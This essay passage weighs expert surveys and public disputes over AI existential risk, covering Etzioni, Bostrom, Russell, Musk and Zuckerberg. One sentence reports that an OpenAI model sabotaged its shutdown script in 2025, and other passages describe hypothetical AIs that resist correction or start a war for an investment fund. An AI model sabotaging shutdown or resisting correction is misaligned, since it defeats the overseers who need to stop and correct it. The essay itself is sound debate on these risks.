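| General intelligence conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 90% | 12% | 24% |
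| Greek association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 55% | 13% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 50% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 75% | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom summed this up as a 31% chance that the development would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. That figure combines groups whose answers differed widely. The most cited authors put the chance of existential catastrophe at 8%, while the people who had come to Oxford to discuss general intelligence put it at 24%. The Oxford group was also the largest, with 72 of the 170 replies.

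People who think the subject is nonsense may also be less likely to answer a survey about it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for his criticism of AI, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To test for this, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not answered and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did, and the two from the group of highly cited authors expected human-level machines earlier than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three replies can't settle the question.

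Müller and Bostrom finished collecting these answers in 2013, before Hawking, Musk or Gates had made their famous warnings, so at least some leading researchers already gave real weight to the possibility of a catastrophe. Similar concerns existed decades earlier. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, reported in 1973. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

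### Etzioni asks the Fellows

Etzioni thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people. On 20 September 2016, he published his own survey results in MIT Technology Review, in an article titled *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He complained that Bostrom relied on data collected in Greece and gave neither the response rates nor the wording of his questions, though Müller and Bostrom's paper gives both. Etzioni named the Thessaloniki conference and the Greek association as examples of the groups surveyed, but didn't mention the 100 most cited authors, whose views were the most relevant to his argument.

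For a better sample he turned to the Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, which elects them for sustained contributions over many years. In March 2016 the society emailed 193 of them an anonymous survey for him. It consisted of one question, which gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows replied, or 41%:

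| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

The Fellows were experts. Forty-four of them chose to give their names, including Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the AI textbook. Etzioni printed comments from two respondents. One wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Another called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the "Donald Trump" of AI.

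Etzioni added the 67.5% who chose "more than 25 years" to the 25% who chose "never", and described the combined 92.5% as thinking that superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He concluded that the data did not support predictions that it was in sight. That follows if no one can foresee more than 25 years ahead. But his headline was about whether experts see a threat, and to reach it he also had to assume that something more than 25 years away doesn't threaten anyone now. He didn't argue for that assumption, and in the body of the article he listed "the potential risk of superintelligence" among the valid concerns about AI.

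Etzioni's other remarks that year were closer to the article than to its headline. In *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016), he called malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" on a timescale of 50 to 100 years or more, a position Bostrom could have agreed with.

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine. They objected mainly that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about one, and more than half of the highly cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance to the two bad outcomes combined. The comparison is fair, but Dafoe and Russell overstated its weight. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited researchers and did not mention that only 29 had answered, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. One of the two outcomes, "on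 balance bad", also covers results far short of a catastrophe.

Russell, one of the best-known people worried about AI risk, was among the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he also complained that Etzioni had counted his answer as evidence that experts were not worried. Bostrom would have given the same answer, since he thought the dates in his own survey were too early. If the leading worriers give the same answer about timing as everyone else, that answer can't show who is worried.

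Dafoe and Russell argued that Etzioni's logic would also justify ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change, which are decades away too. They could have slanted the results themselves with the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. That would have stretched the data in the other direction, because a Fellow who expected superintelligence in more than 25 years did not necessarily think it was certain to happen.

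Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump, said he had never meant to endorse it, and reported that Bostrom had accepted an apology by email. He said that he, Dafoe and Russell agreed that people should avoid personal attacks and use data to judge claims about risk, and that the press had misrepresented Bostrom. On the rest, he wrote that "time will tell". He did not explain how a question about dates could show what experts thought about danger.

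### Whether the two surveys conflict

Dafoe and Russell argued that the two sets of results agreed, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, announced that a more detailed comparison had found the same. Readers can check this roughly from the published figures.

The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave median estimates of a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. They gave a 5% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level machines and a 50% chance within thirty. If the chances rise evenly between those points, the combined chance of superintelligence by March 2041, twenty-five years after Etzioni's survey, is about 8%. The same calculation for all 170 respondents, including the enthusiasts from Oxford, gives about 18%.

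This mixes median answers to separate questions, so it describes no actual person. Still, both figures are far below one half. Someone who held either view and had to choose among Etzioni's four answers would choose "more than 25 years", as most of the Fellows did. (That the 8% is so close to the 7.5% of Fellows who chose an earlier date is a coincidence, because one figure is a probability and the other a share of people.)

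The surveys may really differ in how many respondents answered "never". A quarter of the Fellows did, while in the earlier survey 16.5% of respondents said there would never be a 90% chance of human-level machines, and only 4.1% said the same of a 50% chance. The Fellows may have been more sceptical, but Etzioni also asked about superintelligence, which is harder to reach than human-level AI, and his respondents could express doubt only by choosing a date or ruling it out.

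Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, criticized both surveys. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017), he pointed out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were leading experts, and that people at a conference on artificial general intelligence might be expected to think it would arrive early. He found Etzioni's question ambiguous and its four answer options too coarse to support many conclusions.

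Early in 2017 Walsh ran his own survey, using Müller and Bostrom's definition and the same three probabilities. He asked 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and, for comparison, 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. The median date for an even chance of human-level machines was 2061 among the AI authors, 2065 among the roboticists and 2039 among the readers. The median in Müller and Bostrom's full sample had been 2040, closer to the readers' date than to either expert group's.

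Etzioni was right that Bostrom's overall figures made the field look more excited than it was, but correcting for this makes less difference than he thought. With only the most cited authors, the median date moves from 2040 to 2050, or to 2061 if Walsh's sample is the better one. All of these dates are within the lifetime of a student entering the field in 2016. The estimated chance of an existential catastrophe changes more, dropping from 18% to 8%. That is a strong reason not to quote Bostrom's total as the opinion of AI experts, but an 8% chance of catastrophe is still too high to describe as "not a threat".

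Neither Etzioni nor Müller and Bostrom asked whether anyone should be working on the problem yet, which was what Ng and Russell disagreed about. Müller and Bostrom ran their survey before the celebrity warnings and Etzioni ran his after, but their questions were too different to show whether the warnings had changed anyone's mind.

### "Very much a fringe argument"

Etzioni made a broader claim in March 2018, at a private conference that Jeff Bezos and Amazon held in Palm Springs, California. Brooks had been debating AI risk on stage with Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster who shared Musk's fears, and the exchange had turned personal. During questions, Etzioni climbed onto the stage, with Brooks urging him on, and criticised Harris for three minutes. According to Metz, he said that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers, not the researchers working on AI,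 and that among AI scientists the idea that people should start worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument".

His own survey could not support this, since he had never asked the Fellows whether they worried. He was also wrong about who took Musk's side. Russell was an AI researcher, and DeepMind and OpenAI both had groups working on safety by then. In January 2017, Etzioni had attended a meeting on AI's long-term risks with Hassabis and LeCun as well as Musk and Bostrom. Five months later, Grace had written that concern was "no longer a fringe view", and AI Impacts had by then asked several hundred machine learning researchers about the chance of a very bad outcome.

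He could have defended the weaker claim that superintelligence was a fringe priority among AI researchers. Few of them worked on it in 2018, and many who thought it possible still saw no reason to give it much of their time.

### Warning signs

In 2016 Etzioni had supported his view with tests that AI systems failed. His institute had offered a $50,000 prize for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam, and no entry scored above 60%. Those results showed only what AI systems could do at the time. By September 2019 the institute's own program, Aristo, was scoring more than 90% on such questions.

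In February 2020 Etzioni took a better approach, proposing a list of achievements that would show human-level AI was approaching. He called them canaries in the coal mine. Few other sceptics had said so clearly what would change their minds. A critic reprinted his article on LessWrong, with objections between the paragraphs, as *Response to Oren Etzioni*. In an interview that October, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), Etzioni said he had tired of speculation on both sides and wanted to make the argument more empirical. He said that AI was "a lot closer than we thought" if these achievements occurred, and that otherwise the danger was still hypothetical and decades or even centuries away.

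He told his interviewer that none of the canaries had fallen yet. He considered GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released that summer, "so far short" of true intelligence. All four canaries have changed in the six years since.

Etzioni wrote that a "substantive dialogue on a rich topic" would count as a canary. He had told Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on bag because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa couldn't answer. ChatGPT met his condition by the end of 2022, less than three years after he wrote this, and today's chatbots handle the trophy question easily. In the Stanford interview he described a harder test, which would begin with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and also require a coherent essay. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the exam's reading and writing section and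 700 on its maths section.

**Self-driving cars.** Etzioni said this test would be met only when cars drove as well as people. Waymo's taxis now carry passengers without drivers in several American cities, and the company's crash data show fewer injuries per mile than for human drivers on comparable roads. The cars stay in areas Waymo has prepared for, and remote staff advise them in situations the software can't resolve. They drive as well as people in some places, but not everywhere a person can drive.

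Etzioni thought an AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues, not just read scans. Microsoft's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (June 2025) describes a study in which an AI system and practising physicians worked through simulated versions of very hard published cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system diagnosed about 85% of the cases correctly, and the physicians, who were not allowed to use colleagues or reference works, about 20%. Diagnosis was probably the part of the job that looked hardest in 2020. But the patients were simulated, and a doctor's work also includes examining and treating real ones.

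**Formulating learning problems.** Etzioni thought this the most interesting canary. He compared machine learning to feeding baby penguins, whose parents catch and chew the fish before dropping it into their mouths. People choose the problem, label the data and decide what counts as success, he said, and the machine does only the "last mile" of statistics. A program that did all of this itself would be a warning sign. AI agents can now do much of this work, including labeling data, writing training code, running experiments and changing the design when one fails. People still assign the tasks, so Etzioni's condition has been only partly met.

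By Etzioni's own rule, then, human-level AI is much closer than he thought in 2020. That doesn't show that it is dangerous, and he also predicted that after a canary fell there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. The critic who annotated his article objected that if the canaries show that human-level AI is near, they can't also guarantee plenty of time to prepare for it. He compared Etzioni's plan to cutting the budget for pandemic preparation until an epidemic begins.

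The time between the first canary and human-level AI may still be long. Four years have passed since ChatGPT, and forecasts of the time remaining range from about a year to several decades. Engineers have not finished the off-switch in those four years, as was clear in 2025, when an OpenAI model sabotaged its shutdown script.

Etzioni also compared planning for unlikely catastrophes to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should act as if God exists because being wrong could bring an infinite loss. He was right that infinite stakes can be used to justify almost anything. But the comparison works only if the probability is tiny, and six of the 80 Fellows in his own survey expected superintelligence within 25 years. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, noted that he seemed to accept that superintelligence would be very dangerous if nobody prepared for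 it, and to disagree mainly about how likely it was to arrive soon and how much warning there would be.

Etzioni did not change his mind after ChatGPT was released. In June 2023 he told The New York Times that "hypothetical" was a polite word for what he thought of talk about existential risk. He worried more about the misuse of AI, and in 2024 he founded TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that helped journalists identify faked political images and recordings.

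Etzioni's old distinction between intelligence and autonomy has become harder to rely on. In a 2016 talk that GeekWire reported, he called AlphaGo "nothing more than a fancy calculator" and said his six-year-old son was more autonomous than any AI system. Ten years later, in GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, he described losing patience with ChatGPT because it gave him instructions instead of doing the work itself. He now thinks the move from AI that talks to AI that acts defines the present moment. He can keep the distinction, since an agent that books a flight on request still hasn't chosen its own goals, but companies are now adding autonomy on purpose because customers like him want it.

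## Zuckerberg, Musk and the argument that warnings are irresponsible

Ng and Etzioni mostly complained that the warnings were premature. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, thought the warnings could also do harm. He argued that AI was going to save lives in hospitals and on the roads, so frightening people about it was irresponsible. His public quarrel with Musk lasted three days in July 2017, but the two had disagreed in private since 2014.

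### The dinner and Zuckerberg's remarks of 2016

On 19 November 2014, less than a month after Musk's remark about summoning the demon, Zuckerberg invited him to dinner at his home in Palo Alto. Two researchers from Facebook's new AI lab and two other Facebook executives joined them. According to Metz, who first reported the dinner, the Facebook group tried to convince Musk he was wrong. Yann LeCun, who ran the lab, remembered Musk saying, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

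The phone call doesn't look hypocritical, because Musk didn't think all AI was dangerous. In February 2018 Steven Pinker said on a podcast that Musk would stop building self-driving cars if he were serious about the AI threat. Musk replied on Twitter that Pinker had confused narrow AI, such as a car's, with general AI that had far more computing power and "an open-ended utility function", meaning a goal with no natural stopping point (Morris, 2018). The distinction is sound but harder to maintain in a laboratory, where the same researchers and methods can serve both kinds of system.

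Zuckerberg criticised the warnings several times in 2016. At a mobile phone trade fair that February, he said that "we're nowhere near understanding how intelligence actually works", as reported in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI* (2016). He also called Musk's reaction rather hysterical in an interview with the head of the German publisher Axel Springer, reported in Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg*. He said that machines serve people by default and would continue to do so "unless we really mess something up". Bostrom could have agreed with this, since his book is about how easily people might make such a mistake.

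Zuckerberg cited chess computers to support his view, saying they were good at chess because people had designed them to be, not because they had learned it. This was true of the famous ones, but in December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, played against itself, and within hours was stronger than the best conventional chess program.

Zuckerberg made a better comparison when he likened people worried about AI to someone in the 1800s worrying that planes might one day crash. People built planes first and made them safe afterwards, he said, and nobody would ever have built one if safety had come first. That is roughly how flying became safe, with investigators studying each wreck and manufacturers fixing the faults they found. This worked because a crash kills at most a few hundred people, and everyone else can learn from it. In 1942, physicists on the American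 atomic bomb project faced a different kind of danger, that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and they did the calculations before they tested a bomb.

### Musk asks the governors for a regulator

Musk gave his most political warning on 15 July 2017, at a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island. The Associated Press reported that he first asked some of the governors to lift state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. Then Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs.

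Musk answered that robots would eventually do everything better than people, but he spent more of his answer on what he called "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". His fuller argument, transcribed in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, was that governments usually regulate an industry only after many bad things have happened, the public has protested, and companies have resisted for years. Musk thought this had been tolerable for cars, aircraft, drugs and food because their failures harmed some people but not society as a whole. He said a government that waited for an AI disaster before regulating would be too late.

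He also said that companies would not slow down by themselves, because a firm that doesn't build AI expects a competitor to crush it, and if it pauses, its shareholders ask why the competitor is moving faster. He said a regulator could tell every team to stop until the regulator was convinced that it was safe to continue. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which he said few people would want to abolish because aircraft makers might then cut corners in a bad quarter.

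This is an ordinary argument for regulation, and it was the best part of the speech. But Musk did not say which systems the regulator should examine or how it would recognise a safe one, and in 2017 nobody knew. Most newspapers printed his remark that people would not know how to react until they saw "robots going down the street killing people". He had a more instructive example, which involved no killer robots and which he had used before in a Werner Herzog documentary. An investment fund tells its AI to maximise the value of its portfolio, and the AI buys defence stocks, bets against consumer stocks and starts a war.

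Some governors doubted that they should regulate such a young technology. Others were awed by Musk. John Hickenlooper of Colorado told National Public Radio that hearing him speak had felt like being in the presence of Alexander Graham Bell or Thomas Edison.

### How researchers took the speech

Pedro Domingos, a machine learning professor at the University of Washington, answered on Twitter with one word, "sigh". He told Wired that many researchers had tried to educate Musk about real and imaginary dangers and that "none of it has made a dent".

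Several researchers thought Musk had the facts wrong. He had told the governors that he had access to the most advanced AI. David Ha, a deep learning researcher at Google, replied that he had it too and "frankly I'm not impressed at all by it". Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk’s Warnings About Artificial Intelligence* printed Ha's tweet and one by François Chollet, also of Google, who wrote that AI made "a few existing threats worse" and that it was unclear whether it created new ones. In August, after Musk tweeted that AI posed "vastly more risk" than North Korea, the law professor Ryan Calo objected that nothing in the research literature suggested AI could fully model the intelligence of even a lower mammal.

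Ha and Calo described the systems of 2017 correctly, but Musk was talking about later ones. Chollet's point was more interesting, because if AI only worsens familiar dangers, the agencies that already deal with fraud, weapons and unsafe cars can deal with AI too. A machine that resists correction because correction would interfere with its goal would be a new threat, so his doubt is about whether anyone will build one. Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, came close to denying that anyone would when she said that "machine values are human values". They are in the sense that people choose them, but the investment fund in Musk's example also chose its AI's goal.

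Other critics thought Musk had the wrong priorities. Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the AAAI, gave the longest answer, in Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk*. He called takeover by superintelligence "rather far-fetched" and complained that Musk's "megaphone" was distorting the public debate. He said the Obama administration's 2016 report on AI had left superintelligence out because it was not a valid concern. The report does discuss superintelligence, but its conclusion that long-term concerns about it should have little effect on current policy supports Kambhampati's priorities. He granted, as Ng had earlier, that he couldn't object to "a small set of people" thinking about such worries.

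Calo was blunter, telling Wired it was always interesting to hear Musk talk about AI killing people "when a person died in a car he built that was self-driving", according to Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems*. He meant the driver of a Tesla that crashed in Florida in May 2016 while its Autopilot system was steering.

Etzioni objected to the speech's priorities and its remedy. In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, he called Musk's "obsession" a distraction from jobs and weapons, and said that AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". He preferred research on "AI guardians", systems that would check whether other AI systems obeyed the law. In September he took a milder position in The New York Times, proposing rules for the uses of AI, including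 one requiring machines to disclose that they are not human.

People's views of the danger did not determine their views on regulation. Toby Walsh called the speech alarmist but wanted governments to start regulating immediately. He told Discover that the AI that needed rules was "the stupid AI we have today", with its biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and heavy use of personal data. Martin Ford, who writes books about automation, thought Musk's concern was legitimate, though probably at least 30 to 50 years early. He opposed immediate regulation because the United States was competing with China.

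Walsh also thought worry was unnecessary because a healthy community of researchers was already working on keeping superintelligent machines safe and would probably have the safeguards ready in time. He had just said that the problem did not need immediate attention. These claims are compatible only if enough people were already working on it, and in 2017 there were few, some of them paid from Musk's $10 million.

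No AI researcher quoted in Inverse, Discover or Futurism defended the speech outright. Walsh came closest, by agreeing about regulation. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told TheWrap that Musk was "definitely too negative" and that many AI researchers were more positive, since they wouldn't work in the field if they expected it to doom society. That may well be true, but it is also a reason to discount their optimism, because people who expected doom would have chosen other careers.

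Reporters chose whom to call, and a researcher who half agreed with Musk had little reason to tweet about it. Stuart Russell had defended the underlying concern eight months earlier. That summer Matthew Rahtz, who was studying AI in Zürich, described a "persistent sense of unease" about his field in *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?* (Rahtz, 2017), published in a newsletter for AI researchers. He wrote that the worries of economists, philosophers and the mass media had "gradually seeped into" him. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who thought Musk's views were extreme, told Metz in 2018 that Zuckerberg's were extreme too.

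### The livestream and the tweet

Zuckerberg responded on Sunday 23 July, eight days after the speech, when a viewer asked about Musk's fears during a Facebook Live question session. IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'* has the fullest account of his reply. He said he didn't understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that in some ways he thought it was "pretty irresponsible".

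He then said that AI was already helping doctors diagnose disease and match drugs to patients, and that it might eliminate car accidents, one of the top causes of death. He argued that anyone arguing against AI was therefore arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis, and he didn't see how people could do that "in good conscience". He allowed that builders had to be careful about what they built and how people would use it, but he found the idea of slowing down "really questionable".

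AIwire (2017) wrote that Musk had not, to its knowledge, objected to medical advances from AI, and that Zuckerberg and others seemed to be talking past him. This was partly true. The World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg disagree* (2017) pointed out that Zuckerberg used "AI" loosely to mean any software with some AI in it, such as Jarvis, the assistant he had programmed for his house. Musk did not object to Jarvis. But he had asked for a regulator that could make every company pause, so Zuckerberg was right that Musk wanted to slow AI down.

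Musk replied on Twitter early on Tuesday 25 July: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." He gave no argument. The same day Andrew Ng tweeted "Kudos" to Zuckerberg for speaking out against "AI fear mongering", according to the Philippine news site Interaksyon.

That evening Zuckerberg wrote a post about a paper by researchers at Facebook, Cornell and Tsinghua, which had won an award at a leading computer vision conference. He didn't mention Musk. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, took the award as a hint that Zuckerberg understood the subject well enough. Zuckerberg also made a better argument than he had in the livestream, writing that every improvement in basic methods improves many systems at once, from medical diagnosis and self-driving cars to news feeds and search results. If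 so, a government can't easily slow dangerous AI without also slowing useful AI.

### Lives lost to delay

The argument from lost benefits doesn't depend on Zuckerberg's optimism about superintelligence. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. If driverless cars could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to more deaths than most wars. A politician who caused the delay would never face complaints on the victims' behalf, because nobody could tell which of the dead the cars would have saved.

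Musk himself believed that alarm about a useful technology can cost lives. In October 2016 he told reporters that if a negative article dissuades people from using an autonomous vehicle, "you're killing people", as quoted in The Independent's *Elon Musk warns that people thinking negatively about self-driving cars could kill*. On a Tesla earnings call in 2018, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk blames ‘misleading’ media for publicizing self-driving car deaths*, he called such coverage "incredibly irresponsible", almost the words Zuckerberg had used about him. He added that lawsuits would mislead the public even if the cars were 90% safer, because "the 90 percent of people who didn't die are not suing." He and Zuckerberg therefore agreed that such alarm can be harmful, but Musk had to hold that superintelligence was dangerous enough to be an exception.

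Allan Dafoe and Russell had already answered a version of the argument in their 2016 reply to Etzioni, who had written that gloomy predictions often ignore AI's benefits. They compared this to accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity. A power station's benefits, they argued, are no reason to stop working on preventing a meltdown. They added that the criticism didn't apply to Bostrom, who expects enormous benefits if people succeed in controlling AI.

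The nuclear comparison shows that people who warn about AI need not be against it, but it doesn't answer Zuckerberg's worry about what frightened people do. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Italy voted against nuclear power and closed its reactors, and countries that give up nuclear power usually burn more coal or gas for a time. Coal smoke kills people every year, even without an accident. Zuckerberg could say that Dafoe and Russell were like the engineers, quietly making reactors safer, while Musk was campaigning to delay construction. The comparison defends research on AI risk very well, but it is a much weaker defense of Musk's speech.

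### How small a risk would justify a year's delay?

Suppose that a warning delays useful AI by one year, and that the extra year also makes an AI catastrophe slightly less likely. Counting only lives, the delay is worth it if

*r* × 7.5 billion > *L*

where *r* is the reduction in the probability that everyone dies, 7.5 billion is roughly the world's population in 2017, and *L* is the number of people AI would have saved in that year. The break-even values of *r* are small:

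| Lives AI would have saved in the year | Smallest reduction in the risk that justifies the delay |
|---|---|
| 1.2 million (every road death) | 0.016 percentage points, or 1 in 6,250 |
| 11.2 million (every road death and 10 million from disease) | 0.15 percentage points, or about 1 in 670 |
| 56 million (every death in the world, from any cause) | 0.75 percentage points, or about 1 in 134 |

Even if AI could abolish death, cutting the risk of extinction by less than one percentage point would justify delaying it by a year. For anyone who also counts the people who would have been born later, a much smaller reduction would be enough.

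The calculation doesn't settle the argument in Musk's favor, because its result depends on the value of *r*. If the total risk is one in a million, eliminating it would save 7,500 lives on average, far fewer than the roads kill in a year. The most cited researchers surveyed by Müller and Bostrom put the chance of existential catastrophe at 8%. If that means extinction, a year's delay would have to remove only about one five-hundredth of the risk to outweigh a year's road deaths.

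Don Howard, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, objected to this way of reasoning in *Apocalyptomania*, a reply to the governors' speech. He called it absurd because "every innovation carries with it a tiny, tiny risk" of some unimagined cataclysm. Anyone free to invent the probability can indeed use the formula to forbid anything. But 1 in 6,250 is not a tiny risk. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about 1 in 10,000 a year, and a damaged core threatens far fewer people. They can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody could do the same for superintelligence in 2017, so Howard had a point about how little evidence supported the estimates, but not about their size.

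The value of *r* also depends on what people do with the extra year. If nobody works on safety, the year doesn't help. It could even make things worse if careful companies stop and careless ones continue, which is why Musk wanted a regulator to hold back every team at once. An American regulator could not have held back teams in China, as Ford in effect pointed out.

A government might also slow one kind of AI and leave the rest alone, in which case *L* would be much smaller. That looked feasible in 2017, when the software in a driverless car had little to do with any plausible route to superintelligence. Zuckerberg's remark about shared methods has become truer since then. Doctors now use general-purpose language models, which are the systems most people worried about AI risk have in mind.

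The warnings may not have delayed anything. In March 2018 the governor of Arizona ordered Uber to stop testing self-driving cars in the state, but he did so because one of them had hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. No comparable order followed Musk's speech. Zuckerberg's argument is a good reason to oppose a long, general halt to AI on weak evidence. It is a weaker criticism of what Musk had done by July 2017, because there was no known case of someone being harmed by a delay he had caused.

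### What each man stood to gain

Both men had money at stake. Facebook was one of Silicon Valley's largest investors in AI, according to the news agency AFP's *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017), and used AI to decide what two billion people saw. A regulator with the power Musk described could have stopped Facebook's projects.

Musk's interests were more mixed. Tesla needed machine learning as much as Facebook did, and talking about robots that kill people in the street had no obvious benefit for a man selling self-driving cars. But he had also founded Neuralink, which aimed to connect brains to computers, and he presented this as a way for people to keep up with superintelligence. A pause for everyone might have helped OpenAI, which he had co-founded, catch up with Google. The warnings also brought him attention. Big Think (2017) repeated Vanity Fair's claim that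 some in Silicon Valley thought he was less interested in saving the world than in "buffing his brand".

These motives are a reason to check what each man said, but they can't show which of them was right. Zuckerberg's shares in Facebook, for example, don't affect how many people die in car accidents.

### What they have built since

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the same year he founded an AI company, xAI. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, the California safety bill that Ng campaigned against. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on Musk's social network, and Fortune (2025) wrote that he had put speed before safety in trying to overtake OpenAI. SpaceX took over xAI in early 2026.

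Zuckerberg told Congress in April 2018 that many of Facebook's AI systems made decisions "in ways that people don't really understand". His company, now called Meta, later published the weights of its Llama language models for anyone to download and modify. In 2025 he set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, and wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

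## The view that celebrity messengers set back acceptance

Zuckerberg worried that the warnings would slow AI down. Other critics have suggested that practitioners would have taken AI risk more seriously if Hawking, Musk and Gates had kept quiet. This claim goes further than saying that the celebrities argued badly or annoyed people. It is true only if their warnings put off researchers who would otherwise have found the risk plausible, worked on it or spoken up about it.

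Most critics made only part of this case, and some were thinking of politicians or the public. Their arguments are still worth combining, because each suggests a different way a warning could have done harm.

### Authority borrowed from other fields

None of the three celebrities had worked in AI research. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, the sociologist Vassilis Galanos (2019) calls such people "expanding experts", meaning people with undeniable expertise in physics or business whom the press quoted on AI despite their questionable knowledge of it. Galanos drew on expert studies, the branch of sociology concerned with how people come to count as experts, to compile a chronology of the warnings from 2014 to 2018 and trace their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos found that AI experts were largely absent from these debates and recommended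 that governments bring them in.

If that is right, a researcher might understandably have dismissed the whole subject. Nobody has time to examine every alarming claim, and it is sensible to doubt a claim about your own field when its best-known supporters have never worked in it. The researchers who answered Musk's 2017 speech by questioning his knowledge seem to have reasoned this way. But this reasoning fails when better-informed people hold the same view more quietly. Stuart Russell, for example, had co-signed the Independent article, but its headline named only Hawking.

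The order of events is weak evidence of influence, though. Even if officials wrote about superintelligence after Musk had talked about it, they could have taken the idea from Bostrom's book. How they used the idea also matters. The European Parliament's February 2017 resolution on robotics mentions Frankenstein's monster in its opening and notes that AI might one day surpass human intellect, but most of its recommendations are about practical matters, such as who should pay when a robot causes an accident. The Obama administration's 2016 report gave superintelligence little weight in current policy. AI researchers also took part in the American debate, speaking at public workshops that the administration held at several universities while preparing the report.

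Galanos studied newspapers and governments, not machine learning researchers. The study supports the premise that famous outsiders got a lot of attention, but it can't show that this made researchers take AI risk less seriously.

### Pictures of the Terminator

The presentation of the warnings might have put off even researchers who didn't care who was speaking. In January 2015 DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), wrote a short essay, *General Purpose Learning Machines*, for Edge, a website that put one question a year to scientists and writers. They cited Hollywood's very negative portrayals of future AI and wrote that it was "perhaps not surprising that doomsday images are appearing" in the media. They did not mention Musk, who had been an early investor in their company.

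Press coverage mixed up the warnings with films. The Independent article began with a Johnny Depp film, and The Daily Dot ended its report of Musk's demon remark with a joke about Skynet. When Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, told a conference that AI would not destroy humanity, Business Insider illustrated its report with a still from *Terminator 2*. Some people who shared the celebrities' concern disliked the coverage too. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, complained that the media "relentlessly focuses" on Musk, Hawking and Gates, and directed readers to the views of AI researchers. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which was then giving out Musk's $10 million.

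The films could do harm because they get the argument wrong. In films, a machine usually wakes up and turns on its makers. A researcher who knows that software doesn't do this can reject the film and believe that this also refutes Bostrom's argument, which doesn't require the machine to be conscious or malicious. Michael Littman's remark in 2015 about computers "suddenly waking up" looks like an example. The confusion may have lasted. A decade of celebrity warnings had made the conclusion famous, but 63% of the AI experts in Field's 2025 survey had either never heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main steps in Bostrom's argument, or knew only the name.

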